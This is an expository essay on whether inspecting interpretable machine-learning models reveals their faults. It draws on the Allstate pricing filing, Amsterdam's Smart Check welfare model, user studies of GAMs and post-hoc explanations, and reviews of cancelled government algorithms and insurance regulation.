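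American insurance law generally requires prices to follow risk, so that drivers who cost the insurer the same amount pay the same. A plan that considers who already pays a lot, or who is likely to leave, departs from this rule even if its predictions are all accurate. Maryland's regulators disapproved the filing. Allstate told The Markup that the outlet's reporting was "inaccurate and misleading" because the company had never used the plan, and that its rating plans complied with state law. It didn't dispute the pattern in that reply.

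The rejection applied only to Maryland. Consumer Reports (2020) says a few other states also refused, but ten allowed Allstate to use a retention model. Texas drivers sued after the investigation came out. In California, a federal court had paused a similar case in 2016 so that the state's insurance commissioner could give an opinion. The Markup's *Newly Public Documents Allege Allstate Overcharged Loyal California Customers $1 Billion* (2022) reports that the two sides had just agreed to try mediation.

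It is unclear how much of the model itself the regulators could read. They had documentation as well as the list of price changes, whereas the reporters relied on the list. The Markup (2020) calls the filing the most detailed public source on the retention model, but the list contains results, not the model's rules or weights. The reporters' simple rule was a kind of post-hoc explanation, so the program may have used a different rule.

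Inspection in the strict sense may therefore have contributed little. The regulators' questions mattered more, because they produced the customer data that made the fault visible. There is good evidence that review stopped the plan in Maryland, since the regulators had the power to refuse it and their refusal is on record, although The Markup dates the filing to 2013 in one article and 2014 in another. Ordinary review caught this fault, which a test of how well the model predicted cancellations would have missed. Comparing price rises between customers with the same risk would have exposed it quickly.

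### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare department tried to avoid such problems by choosing a readable model and testing it for bias before using it. Caseworkers check each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can ask for bank records or visit people's homes. The investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the first check. The aim was to investigate fewer people and find more errors.

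The fullest accounts come from a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists. The Pulitzer Center also published the main story as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Amsterdam gave the journalists several versions of the model. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so its staff ran the journalists' tests on the real data and returned the totals.

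Amsterdam chose an explainable algorithm for Smart Check over more opaque alternatives, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a readable model that adds up one curve per input. It had 15 inputs and flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. The model's entry in a public register of algorithms, the City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, lists information about the applicant's address, housing, income, assets and earlier benefits.

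Smart Check's designers left out sex, nationality and age, as well as proxies such as postcodes. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and their advocates, had pressed for some of these changes. It still rejected the project in March 2022, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that the model was out of proportion to the problem. People improved Smart Check by questioning a list of proposed inputs, which they could do without the model's curves. Evolv's staff could have questioned the use of commuting distance in the same way.

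### Testing for bias, and testing again

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It then used the model to score applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts check the ones it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. In May 2022 the results showed that the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men.

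Whether such a model is fair depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

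The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the last. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data warranted an investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones, and this difference is why the measures conflict.

The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flagged. This is the proportion flagged multiplied by the proportion of flags that are wrong, which for non-Dutch applicants is 53.0% × 33.3%, or 17.7%. Lowering it requires flagging fewer of them or being right about them even more often, and the second would widen the gap in the bottom row. Lighthouse Reports found that this gap grew after the city's correction.

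The city made the correction by changing how much weight each past case had in training. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had warranted an investigation and more weight to those whose applications had not. It did the opposite for Western applicants. This weakened the link the model learned between serious errors and characteristics that non-Western applicants shared.

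On the test data, the correction almost removed the difference between Western and non-Western applicants. The city also measured a 20% improvement in accuracy over its caseworkers. But men were still as likely to be wrongly flagged as before, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had widened. Journalists found the gap for parents, which the city hadn't tested for.

A trial on live applications followed in 2023. Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August, and the city's register from April to July. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and the results were bad in three ways:

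- It flagged more people for investigation than the old process, although the aim was to flag fewer.
- It was hardly better than the caseworkers at picking out applications that needed investigating.
- Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

The threshold of 0.56 probably caused the extra investigations. More than half of the training cases warranted investigation, because they were people whom caseworkers had already suspected, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants overall. Suppose the true share was 50% in the training data and 7% among new applicants, and nothing else differed. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 / 0.44, or 1.27. Among new applicants, the odds would be 1.27 × (0.07 / 0.93), or about 0.096, which is a chance of only 9%. To flag only people with a chance of at least 56%, the city would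 have had to set the threshold near 0.94. Lighthouse Reports points out that raising the threshold would have been easy.

The reversed bias is harder to explain. The city had deployed the corrected model, so its curves were presumably the same in the trial as in the tests, and nobody could have seen the reversal by reading them. The applicants may have changed, or the investigators may have judged them differently. Chance may also have played a part. If the model wrongly flagged 160 people, for example, and men and women were equally at risk, a split at least as uneven as 88 to 72, a difference of 22%, would occur about a quarter of the time.

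### Why Amsterdam stopped

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." He later said he would have found it hard to justify a trial that showed "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. Paul de Koning, who managed the trial, had wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

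The caseworkers resumed their old task. The city's own analysis found that they had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often, as the model had in the trial. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the journalists that returning to that process was a decision too, since it had its own bias. Groot Wassink announced in a 2024 letter to the council, the City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, that the city would add random checks to its usual ones to find out whether bias affected whom it investigated.

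Smart Check is the clearest example so far of a transparent model that an organisation dropped, but inspecting the model didn't reveal the fault that ended its use. People found each of the biases by comparing errors between groups. Because the model was readable, the city could show how it worked, and journalists could see how it would score an imaginary applicant. Even with the model and its results, Lighthouse Reports found it difficult to attribute the poorer performance to any one cause.

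The evidence that the test results caused the decision is strong, because the official who made it publicly explained his reasons soon afterwards. He mentioned bias and the political criticism it would bring, and the model's failure to outperform caseworkers would have made continuing harder to defend. An unreadable model with the same results would very probably have been dropped too, though it might not have reached a trial, since the city required explainability.

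## Experiments on whether people find faults by reading a model

People on Amsterdam's Smart Check project could read the model's 15 curves, but the city found its biases by comparing error rates. The asthma and Amazon stories rest on the assumption that someone who reads a model will notice its faults. Researchers have tested this assumption since the 1990s with neurologists, data scientists and thousands of online workers.

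### Neurologists and rules that pointed the wrong way

Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, studied rules for spotting early dementia. Their data included patients' answers to two standard memory tests, along with age, sex and education. Doctors usually compare the total score on such a test with a threshold.

FOCL, a rule-learning program, produced short lists of rules from these data. One list classified patients as normal if they had more than five years of schooling and knew neither the date nor the name of a nearby street. A neurologist would count both gaps in knowledge as signs of dementia.

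FOCL builds a rule one condition at a time, and each new condition has to separate the patients who met the earlier ones. Few patients are left for the last conditions, so a patient's lucky guess or a wrong diagnosis can make a question look informative. Several conditions may also fit the data equally well, and the program doesn't favour the one that makes medical sense.

The researchers added *sign constraints*, which they called monotonicity constraints. Before training, a person states in which direction each input may count, and the program then ignores any condition that goes the other way. Errors in recalling an address, for example, could count only as evidence of dementia. The researchers ran FOCL on 50 random splits of the data, with 210 patients for training and 105 for testing:

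| | Without sign constraints | With sign constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.6% | 90.7% |
| Conditions per list | 4.65 | 4.30 |
| Conditions that contradicted medical knowledge | 2.13 | 0 |

Almost half the conditions in the unconstrained lists counted as evidence in the wrong direction, and removing them did not reduce accuracy. The researchers also reversed every constraint, so that old age, for example, could count only as evidence against dementia. Accuracy fell only to 88.1%, so someone checking accuracy alone would have had little reason to suspect that the rules were medically absurd.

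Two neurologists then rated how willing they would be to follow each of 32 lists, half of them learned with the constraints, on a scale from 0 to 10. The first gave the unconstrained lists an average of 3.25 and the constrained ones 5.56. The second gave averages of 0.25 and 2.38. The second neurologist's ratings are better evidence, because the first worked on the project and knew its aims.

*Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts*, a 2001 paper that its journal posted online in 2018, added a second data set, on the risk of intellectual disability. The constrained rules were again at least as accurate, and on average experts were more willing to use them.

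These results make it more believable that the pneumonia project's doctors objected to the asthma rule. But the neurologists read lists of about five conditions, while the pneumonia rule sets averaged 204 rules. The researchers also asked the neurologists how willing they were to use a list, not what was wrong with it.

A sign constraint would have kept the rule learner from counting asthma as evidence of survival. But the asthma pattern was real, unlike the wrong signs in the dementia rules, which were mostly noise. A program that can't give asthma a protective effect may therefore give one to wheezing instead, as in the earlier made-up hospital. With the constraint, nobody would have seen the odd rule that led the team to ask how hospitals treated patients with asthma.

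### Seeing the coefficients while using the model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 online workers. They tested how people consult a model about particular cases, rather than how they review it before anyone uses it. The participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a linear regression. They all saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw the model's coefficients.

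The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, no matter how few bedrooms the apartment had. To test whether people would notice when this made a price far too high, the researchers made up an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the prediction.

In the first experiment, people who saw the coefficients of a simple two-input model were best at guessing what it would predict. But people who saw coefficients corrected the inflated price *less* than those who saw only the prediction. The researchers then varied the set-up:

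| Experiment | Participants | Set-up | Effect of seeing coefficients on correcting the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Corrected it less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Corrected it less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before hearing of the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 397 of 800 | No warning | Corrected it less |
| 4 | 403 of 800 | Warning that the apartment was unusual | No clear difference |

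The researchers suggest that the numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. The third and fourth experiments fit this explanation, because the harm disappeared when people had already thought about the apartment or were warned to look at it closely. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients of a larger model did worst at guessing its predictions and at estimating ordinary prices.

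The participants were lay people who were paid between $1 and $2.50 to price apartments, and they were not asked to audit a model. The researchers had time, training and a reason to look for a weakness, and they found the fault by reading the model. They write that they could easily see it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and that this would have been harder to find in a black box.

The participants were more like a doctor who sees a patient's risk score with the six terms that raised it most. A hospital that relies on busy doctors to catch a model's errors this way may gain little from a readable model, and could do better by having someone review the model before doctors use it.

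### Data scientists and planted faults

Data scientists are most likely to do such a review. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) reported how 11 of them at a large technology company dealt with faults that the researchers had planted. Caruana was a co-author, and some of the researchers had built the software that drew the curves.

The participants received 1994 American census data and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six worked with a GAM, and the other five with a less readable model and charts from SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs. The researchers then asked questions that pointed towards the faults, such as how age was related to income. They counted a fault as found if the participant expressed any confusion or suspicion about it.

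In one case they had replaced the age of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age, to imitate a common way of filling in missing data. This produced a spike at 38. The results for four of the planted faults were:

| Fault | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in as 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Education included twice, as two inputs | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
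| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |

One participant reading the GAM said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." When Caruana and his co-authors saw an equally odd heart-rate curve in the pneumonia study, they went back to the data. A chart can prompt readers to check the data, but only if they question what looks odd.

Participants did better on general questions. Ten of the 11 recognised that a model from 1994 might not work on current data, and eight recognised that 20 misclassified people were too few to suggest useful improvements.

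Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the names of the inputs so that the least important ones appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but few voiced a specific suspicion, and they rated the model about as ready for use as the others did. Only 18.3% of all participants rated its readiness low, and 14.2% were neutral.

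Few participants knew what the charts meant. When the researchers asked about the score on the single-input charts, 1.9% of the answers were accurate and another 7.5% were partly right. A person who doesn't know the units can spot a spike but can't judge whether it matters.

People using the GAM still answered factual questions about the charts more accurately than people using SHAP, and they found the task less demanding. More experienced people also read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. This agrees with *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), which cites a 2015 study by Kulesza and colleagues as evidence that users who understand a model are better at debugging it.

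### Explanations of faults that nobody suspects

The census model had named inputs that a reader could think about. An image classifier takes in pixels, so people usually depend on post-hoc explanations to find out what it relies on. The husky experiment suggested that these explanations help, but the pictures showed an easily recognised cue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined whether the explanations help users who do not know what the fault might be.

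The researchers trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. For each faulty classifier, the training pictures in one category carried a false cue, which was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a classifier relied on the cue, they added it to pictures that the classifier had placed in other categories. They called the classifier faulty if more than 85% of these pictures switched to the category trained with the cue, and normal if fewer than 10% did.

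When the researchers gave a faulty classifier pictures that contained the cue, several methods highlighted it if it was a tag or stripes. The methods did worse with the blur, which covers an area with no distinct object in it. Some also wrongly indicated that normal classifiers relied on a cue.

The harder test used ordinary pictures without the cue, because someone who doesn't know about a tag may have no tagged pictures to examine. On these pictures, none of the methods reliably distinguished faulty classifiers from normal ones.

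The researchers also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers told one group that the classifier might rely on a false cue and did not tell the other. Participants saw the predictions alone or with one of three explanations: a heatmap, a score for how much the classifier relied on a named concept, or the training pictures that had influenced it most.

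None of the explanations helped people who had not been warned. Among people who had been warned, only the concept scores helped, and only when the cue was visible. Someone has to name a concept before it can be scored, so the method confirms a suspicion that a person already has.

Researchers noticed a copyright tag in the horse photographs without looking for it, which seems to contradict this. But about a fifth of the horse pictures contained the tag, and the heatmaps highlighted the same corner each time. With only untagged pictures, the researchers would not have seen this pattern.

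*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It argues that some types of explanation may reveal unknown false cues, and it proposes a way to measure this that allows comparisons between all types. So whether an explanation reveals such a cue may depend on the method and on how researchers score it.

Someone who already suspects that a model relies on a cue, such as a tag, can test this directly, without an explanation, by adding the tag to a picture and seeing whether the prediction changes. Adebayo and colleagues did this to confirm the faults in their models.

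### A wrong sign that is not a fault

A reader who notices an odd coefficient can still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In the apartment experiments, the eight-input model gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms because the model already counted bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers thought some participants might have mistaken this for an error.

Suppose that every apartment in a data set has exactly two more rooms than it has bedrooms. Here are two models for the price, in thousands of dollars:

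Model A: price = 300 + 100 × bedrooms + 50 × rooms

Model B: price = 500 + 200 × bedrooms − 50 × rooms

| Apartment | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bedroom, 3 rooms | 550 | 550 |
| 2 bedrooms, 4 rooms | 700 | 700 |
| 3 bedrooms, 5 rooms | 850 | 850 |
| 1 bedroom, 5 rooms (not in the data) | 650 | 450 |

The models agree on every apartment in the data, so testing their accuracy on similar apartments can't distinguish them. A reader would probably object only to Model B, because it subtracts $50,000 for each extra room. But setting that coefficient to zero would raise the first price from $550,000 to $700,000. The negative coefficient makes sense only together with the large weight on bedrooms.

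Real inputs seldom match this exactly, so one model usually fits slightly better than the other. But when the match is close, a small change in the data can reverse a sign.

This matters for the asthma rule too. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) fitted new GAMs to the same pneumonia records and reported that a history of asthma cuts the odds of death by 20%, a term of about −0.22. But the 46 inputs also include a count of diseases that includes asthma. If the first disease on that count added 0.30, a patient with only asthma would have a total of +0.08, a slightly higher predicted risk than a patient with no listed disease.

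The asthma term alone doesn't show how the model rates people with asthma. A reader would also need the curve for the disease count.

### Different curves from the same records

The algorithm that fits a model also affects which faults a reader can see. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared several ways to train GAMs and found that they can produce equally accurate models that differ from or even contradict each other.

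A made-up blood test shows how this can happen. Suppose doctors treat everyone with the highest result intensively, so fewer of those patients die. One algorithm allows sudden steps in the curve, and the other draws a straight line on the scale that logistic regression uses:

| Test result | Patients | Deaths | Risk with steps | Risk with a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 30 | 5.0% | 5.4% |
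| 2 | 250 | 20 | 8.0% | 7.0% |
| 3 | 100 | 12 | 12.0% | 9.0% |
| 4 | 50 | 3 | 6.0% | 11.5% |

The AUC is 0.59 with steps and 0.58 with the straight line. The difference is small because only 50 patients had the highest result. Someone who read the stepped curve would see the risk halve at the top and might ask about treatment, but someone who read the straight line would see the risk rise steadily, as expected, and have no reason to ask.

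The straight line is safer for deciding whom to send home, because it still rates the patients with the highest result as the most at risk. But it is safer by luck, and people reading it would learn nothing about the treatment.

Chang and colleagues also found that GAMs that use only a few inputs can miss patterns and be unfair to small groups. This could happen with the pneumonia project's 2005 models, for example, since three of them left out asthma. Chang and colleagues judged GAMs built from decision trees, which include the explainable boosting machine, the most trustworthy. Trees can represent sudden steps, which helps readers look for signs of treatment.

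### Searching for jumps at round numbers

Lengerich and colleagues used tree-based GAMs for that purpose, and they automated part of the reading. Their program examines each curve for two patterns. One is a sudden jump, which it tests by replacing the jump with a sloping line and comparing how well the two versions fit the records:

T = log-likelihood of the original curve − log-likelihood of the smoothed curve

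The log-likelihood measures how probable the recorded deaths are under each version, so a large positive T means the jump helps explain the data. The other pattern is a peak, where risk rises with a test result and then falls. The program ignores valleys because the healthy range for many tests lies in the middle.

Besides the pneumonia records, the researchers used three sets of intensive-care records from one hospital, which cover about three decades. The largest set has 76,540 hospital stays. They found several patterns that follow the cut-offs doctors use:

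- **Sodium.** In all three sets, the risk of death starts to fall once blood sodium passes 150, a common mark for a moderate excess. Patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145, the top of the healthy range. Doctors gave more water and electrolytes at these high levels.
- **Creatinine.** In the newest set, the risk is highest between 3 and 5 and lower above that. The use of continuous dialysis rises sharply at 3 and again at 6.
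- **Age.** The older records show jumps in risk at 50, 55 and 60, which later records smooth out. A jump at 80 remains in all three sets.

The researchers suggest that patients just below a cut-off may be missing treatment that would help them. The curves would then show a fault in medical practice as well as a danger in the model. This is plausible for sodium, but the creatinine curve has another possible explanation. People on long-term dialysis can have very high creatinine without being acutely ill, so their presence may explain some of the fall in risk. The researchers acknowledge that they would need studies that follow new patients to prove the cause.

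They also write that any accurate model trained on these records has learned that severely high sodium is less risky than moderately high sodium. That claim is too strong, because a smoother model could miss this drop in risk and still score almost as well, as in the blood-test example.

The program can check thousands of curves without tiring, unlike a human reader. But it detects only two shapes, and a person still has to know what each input means. In this paper the blood-pressure input is named "systolic", as in the 1997 pneumonia paper, which corrects one of the two wrong names from 2015. The other wrong name, "a history of chest pain", remains.

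### Doctors who edited a model

Caruana also helped to develop GAM Changer, a program that lets doctors change a GAM's curves without writing code. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes a session in which a physician used it on a model for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The model was trained on the records of 26,564 children and had an AUC of 0.865. The physician shared a screen with three other researchers and discussed each change with them before making it.

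They began with body temperature, the most important input:

| Temperature | What the curve showed | What the physician did |
|---|---|---|
| 95 to 96.5°F | A peak in risk at about 96°F | Replaced it with a straight line |
| 100 to 104°F | A level stretch with a dip from 103°F | Flattened the dip |
| 104 to 105.5°F | Many small dips | Made the curve rise or stay level |

The physician worried that a child might die because the score had fallen into one of the dips and failed to trigger treatment, and said that "taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer". The physician also pointed out the risk to children who were breathing unusually slowly, since the model had learned that slower breathing meant less risk.

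The group had to interpret these curves with care because the model had learned to predict which children received treatment for sepsis. Wang and colleagues say this when they describe the data, but they later call the score on the temperature graph the risk of dying from sepsis. If the score predicts treatment, the dip at 103°F means that doctors treated fewer of the children with that temperature for sepsis. This fits the physician's guess that doctors may have waited to see whether medicine for the fever worked.

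This is good evidence that an expert can find several suspicious details in one sitting and fix them. Kaur and colleagues planted faults in their study, but nobody did so here, so we can't tell how many the group missed. The people judging the tool had also built it. In a separate test, they asked seven data scientists whether it was easy to use and suited their work, and the answers were favourable.

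Editing can also do harm, as the example with rooms and bedrooms shows. The program therefore recalculates the model's accuracy after every change, for all patients or for a chosen group such as girls. It also shows which other characteristics are common among the affected patients. An editor can undo any change and must confirm all changes before saving. *GAM Changer* (2021), an earlier paper on the tool, calls for research on how to audit and regulate model editing.

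The program saves every edit with the time and a note where the editor can give the reason. If the pneumonia team or Amazon had kept such a log, there would be a record, made at the time, of what someone saw in the model and what they did about it.

It isn't clear whether any model edited with GAM Changer has gone into use. In 2022, Wang and colleagues described a plan for a large hospital to adapt the edited sepsis model. The 2025 paper by Lengerich and colleagues, which shares two authors with the 2022 paper, mentions that people can edit GAMs but reports no hospital using an edited one. Edited models are probably in use elsewhere, because the data scientists in the 2022 study said it was common to change inputs and settings to satisfy regulators.

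## How often reading a model is what stops it

Nobody knows how often an organisation drops or changes a model because of findings like those of the physician who edited the sepsis model. Organisations rarely say why they cancel a model, and they have even less reason to announce that they changed one. Two groups of researchers have collected cases of cancelled systems from public sources, which allow a rough estimate. Lenders and insurance regulators also routinely question odd variables, but this leaves few public records.

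### Sixty-one government systems

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identified 61 automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. More than half were in North America. Between February and September 2020, the researchers asked experts in each country for examples and searched news reports, official documents and campaign groups' websites. They studied 12 of the systems in more depth and interviewed 23 people.

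The researchers recorded every factor that seemed to influence each decision, so one system can appear in several rows of this table:

| Factor | Systems |
|---|---|
| The agency doubted that the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| The agency worried about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
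| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| The supplier withdrew the system | 3 |

None of the rows covers people reading a model, because the rows record who objected and to what, but not how anyone discovered the problem. If one agency dropped a system after a caseworker spotted a bad rule, and another did so after an auditor compared error rates, both would appear in the top row.

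The descriptions of the North American systems and of ten from continental Europe cover about 43 of the 61 systems, and none gives someone's reading of rules or weights as the reason for stopping. The closest case is LASER, a Los Angeles police programme for predicting crime. In March 2019 an audit by the department's inspector general criticised the programme's inconsistent criteria. But according to the news site MuckRock, the police had already suspended it in August 2018, while the Los Angeles Times reported that the decision followed a public meeting in April 2019. If MuckRock is right, the published audit can't have caused the suspension.

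The count of zero is partly due to which cases the collection includes. Seventeen of the 61 concern facial recognition, which depends on neural networks that nobody can read. Others don't involve predictive models, such as a Canadian payroll system that paid about 150,000 civil servants late or wrongly. Reading a system could have stopped its use only if it had readable parts and someone had access to them.

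In at least three cases, the lack of access was itself one of the objections:

- **Los Angeles County** tested a score from the software company SAS that estimated how likely a child was to come to serious harm. The county's Michael Nash objected that the model didn't show how variables influenced the scores. He also objected to its 95% false positive rate, which could have overwhelmed the child protection system.
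- **Massachusetts** set up a commission on bail, which rejected risk scores for six reasons. One was that companies kept most of the scoring tools secret, so defendants would struggle to challenge a result.
- **Houston's school district** gave up SAS software that rated teachers after teachers and their union sued. SAS had called its algorithm a trade secret, and the court ruled that the teachers had been denied a fair process.

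These cases resemble the pneumonia neural network, which Caruana says his team set aside because nobody could check it. They support the demand for readable models, but they don't show anyone finding a fault by reading one. In Los Angeles, a readable model with the same error rate would have created just as much unnecessary work.

### Forty campaigns against algorithms

In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied 40 campaigns to make organisations abandon algorithms. By the time they wrote, 24 of the algorithms had been abandoned in at least one of the places that used them. The researchers drew on earlier research, three databases of AI incidents, conversations with experts and web searches. They chose cases from many fields, each with enough public documents for a timeline, and stopped adding cases when new ones raised no further themes.

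This is a reasonable way to learn how campaigns unfold, which was their aim, but it doesn't produce a representative sample. They also counted an algorithm as abandoned only if its owner gave it up because of harm it had caused or might cause. If developers quietly scrapped a model after finding a silly rule in it, the case would probably not meet this definition, and no campaigner would have heard of it.

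The researchers describe two ways critics investigated an algorithm, by testing its outputs or by asking how its designers had made their decisions. They have no separate category for reading the algorithm's parts, but they published a short description of each case, so a rough recount is possible.

Seventeen of the 40 cases concern chatbots, image processing, or facial recognition and other surveillance, where there is usually little for a person to read. In two of the other 23, outsiders clearly examined the contents of an algorithm:

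- **Missouri** published a planned algorithm for deciding who could receive care at home and asked for comments. Outside researchers found that it contained logical errors and would severely cut care for a large group of people.
- **Idaho** used an algorithm to set care budgets for people with disabilities. They sued, and the lawsuit forced the state to make the algorithm public. The court found it arbitrary and unconstitutional.

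Even in these cases, reading the rules may not have been decisive. In Missouri, home care nurses filled out assessments so that researchers could estimate the algorithm's effect on 1,200 patients. This outcome testing could have revealed the cuts even if nobody had read the rules. In Idaho, people already knew that their budgets had fallen. Reading the algorithm helped explain why, but only after years of litigation in which their lawyers spent more than 2,000 hours on the case and over $40,000 on experts.

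The collection also includes Amazon's recruiting tool and lists gender bias as the reason the project ended, although Dastin's sources said the tool's results were almost random. If both state algorithms are among the 24 abandoned ones, reading played a part in 2 of 24 cases (8%). Adding Amazon makes it 3 of 24 (13%), but this generously assumes that Amazon's specialists found the bias by reading weights and that the bias ended the project.

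These percentages are very uncertain. Even if the 24 had been a random sample of abandoned algorithms, a count of 2 would be compatible with a true share from about 2% to 26%. The descriptions are only a sentence or two long, so reading the model may have mattered in cases where they don't mention it. The researchers have put their annotated cases online, so anyone could improve the recount by going back to the documents.

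At least six cases appear in both collections, including Houston's teacher ratings, Pittsburgh's predictive policing and a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. The second collection therefore adds less evidence than it seems to that reading a system seldom stops its use.

### Wrong signs in credit scorecards

A cancelled government system often attracts reporters or lawyers. People who build credit models commonly check every coefficient, but when a bank removes a variable from one, nobody outside the bank is likely to notice.

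A credit scorecard is a points system for estimating whether a borrower will repay. Its builders often replace each answer with a number called its *weight of evidence*:

weight of evidence = ln(share of repayers with this answer / share of defaulters with this answer)

Suppose a lender asks applicants how long they have lived at their address, and its past borrowers look like this:

| Time at address | Repayers | Defaulters | Weight of evidence |
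|---|---|---|---|
| Under two years | 20% | 40% | −0.69 |
| Two years or more | 80% | 60% | +0.29 |

The builder then fits a logistic regression that predicts repayment from these numbers:

*s* = β₀ + β₁W₁ + β₂W₂ + …

W₁ is the weight of evidence for an applicant's first answer, and so on. Since a higher W means that repayment is more likely, each coefficient after β₀ should be positive. If the coefficient for time at address is −0.30, the model adds 0.21 to the score of someone who has just moved and subtracts 0.09 from the score of someone who hasn't. This contradicts the lender's records, in which people who had moved recently defaulted more often.

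The usual cause is overlap between inputs, as with rooms and bedrooms in the apartment model. Time at address, for example, might overlap with the applicant's age and time in the same job. The builder can drop the variable, refit the model and carry on. This is inspection in the strict sense, but it is too routine for anyone to write up.

This check would not have caught the asthma rule, because asthma looks protective in both the records and the model, so the signs agree. To catch the fault, someone has to compare the sign with what doctors expect, as Pazzani and colleagues did for dementia.

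### Questions from insurance regulators

American insurance regulators can make a comparison of this second kind. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), to which the state regulators belong, has written guidance called *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* that describes best practices for reviewing the models insurers use to justify their prices. The guidance does not change the legal standards for approving prices.

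In *The State Rating Statutes and Constitutional Policymaking*, the insurers' trade association NAMIC objected that a draft of the guidance told regulators to require evidence of "causation/intuitiveness" for every factor that affects a price, and to examine whether factors acted as proxies. NAMIC called these "major changes to established norms" that had no basis in law.

If a factor must be intuitive, a reviewer should be able to see why it would affect claims. Annual mileage easily meets this requirement, because people who drive more have more chances to crash. A reviewer would question a discount for asthma, even if the insurer's records supported it. The insurer might have a good answer, since Caruana considers the asthma pattern acceptable in a model that only predicts costs.

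Some regulators were apparently asking such questions before the association adopted the guidance. The R Street Institute, a think tank, complained about this in *Some States Jumping the Gun on Predictive Modeling Review*. It said Maine's insurance bureau, whose staff had helped develop the draft, had begun to demand details that insurers had not previously had to disclose about models based on customers' credit records.

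Both organisations were campaigning against closer regulation and may have exaggerated. But insurers would have had little reason to fight over these reviews if regulators never acted on them. The dispute also suggests the check is less standard than it might seem. Regulators in some states were questioning individual factors, but requiring an intuitive reason for every factor was new enough that the industry contested it.

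Companies can also change a model before a regulator sees it. United Policyholders' *Regulators and the Predictive Modeling Challenge* quotes Jim Weiss, an actuary at ISO, a company that develops models for insurers. Weiss, who often prepared the answers to regulators' questions, advised choosing variables with great care. An actuary who expects a question about an odd variable may leave it out, and even a complete record of regulators' objections would miss that case.

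Software can remove some wrong signs without anyone reading them. NAIC has added guidance on *regularized* models, in which the fitting procedure penalises large coefficients. One kind, the lasso, chooses the coefficients that minimise

misfit to the data + λ × Σ|βⱼ|

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the simplest case, when the inputs are unrelated and on the same scale, the lasso moves every coefficient towards zero by the same amount and deletes any that reach it:

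| Coefficient without the penalty | Coefficient with a shift of 0.05 |
|---|---|
| +0.40 | +0.35 |
| −0.03 | 0 (deleted) |
| −0.85 | −0.80 |

A weak negative coefficient, which may be noise, disappears before a reviewer sees the model. A strong pattern such as the asthma effect remains almost unchanged, so a person still has to look for it. NAIC's *Appendix B-RGLM* gives regulators advice meant only for this family of models.

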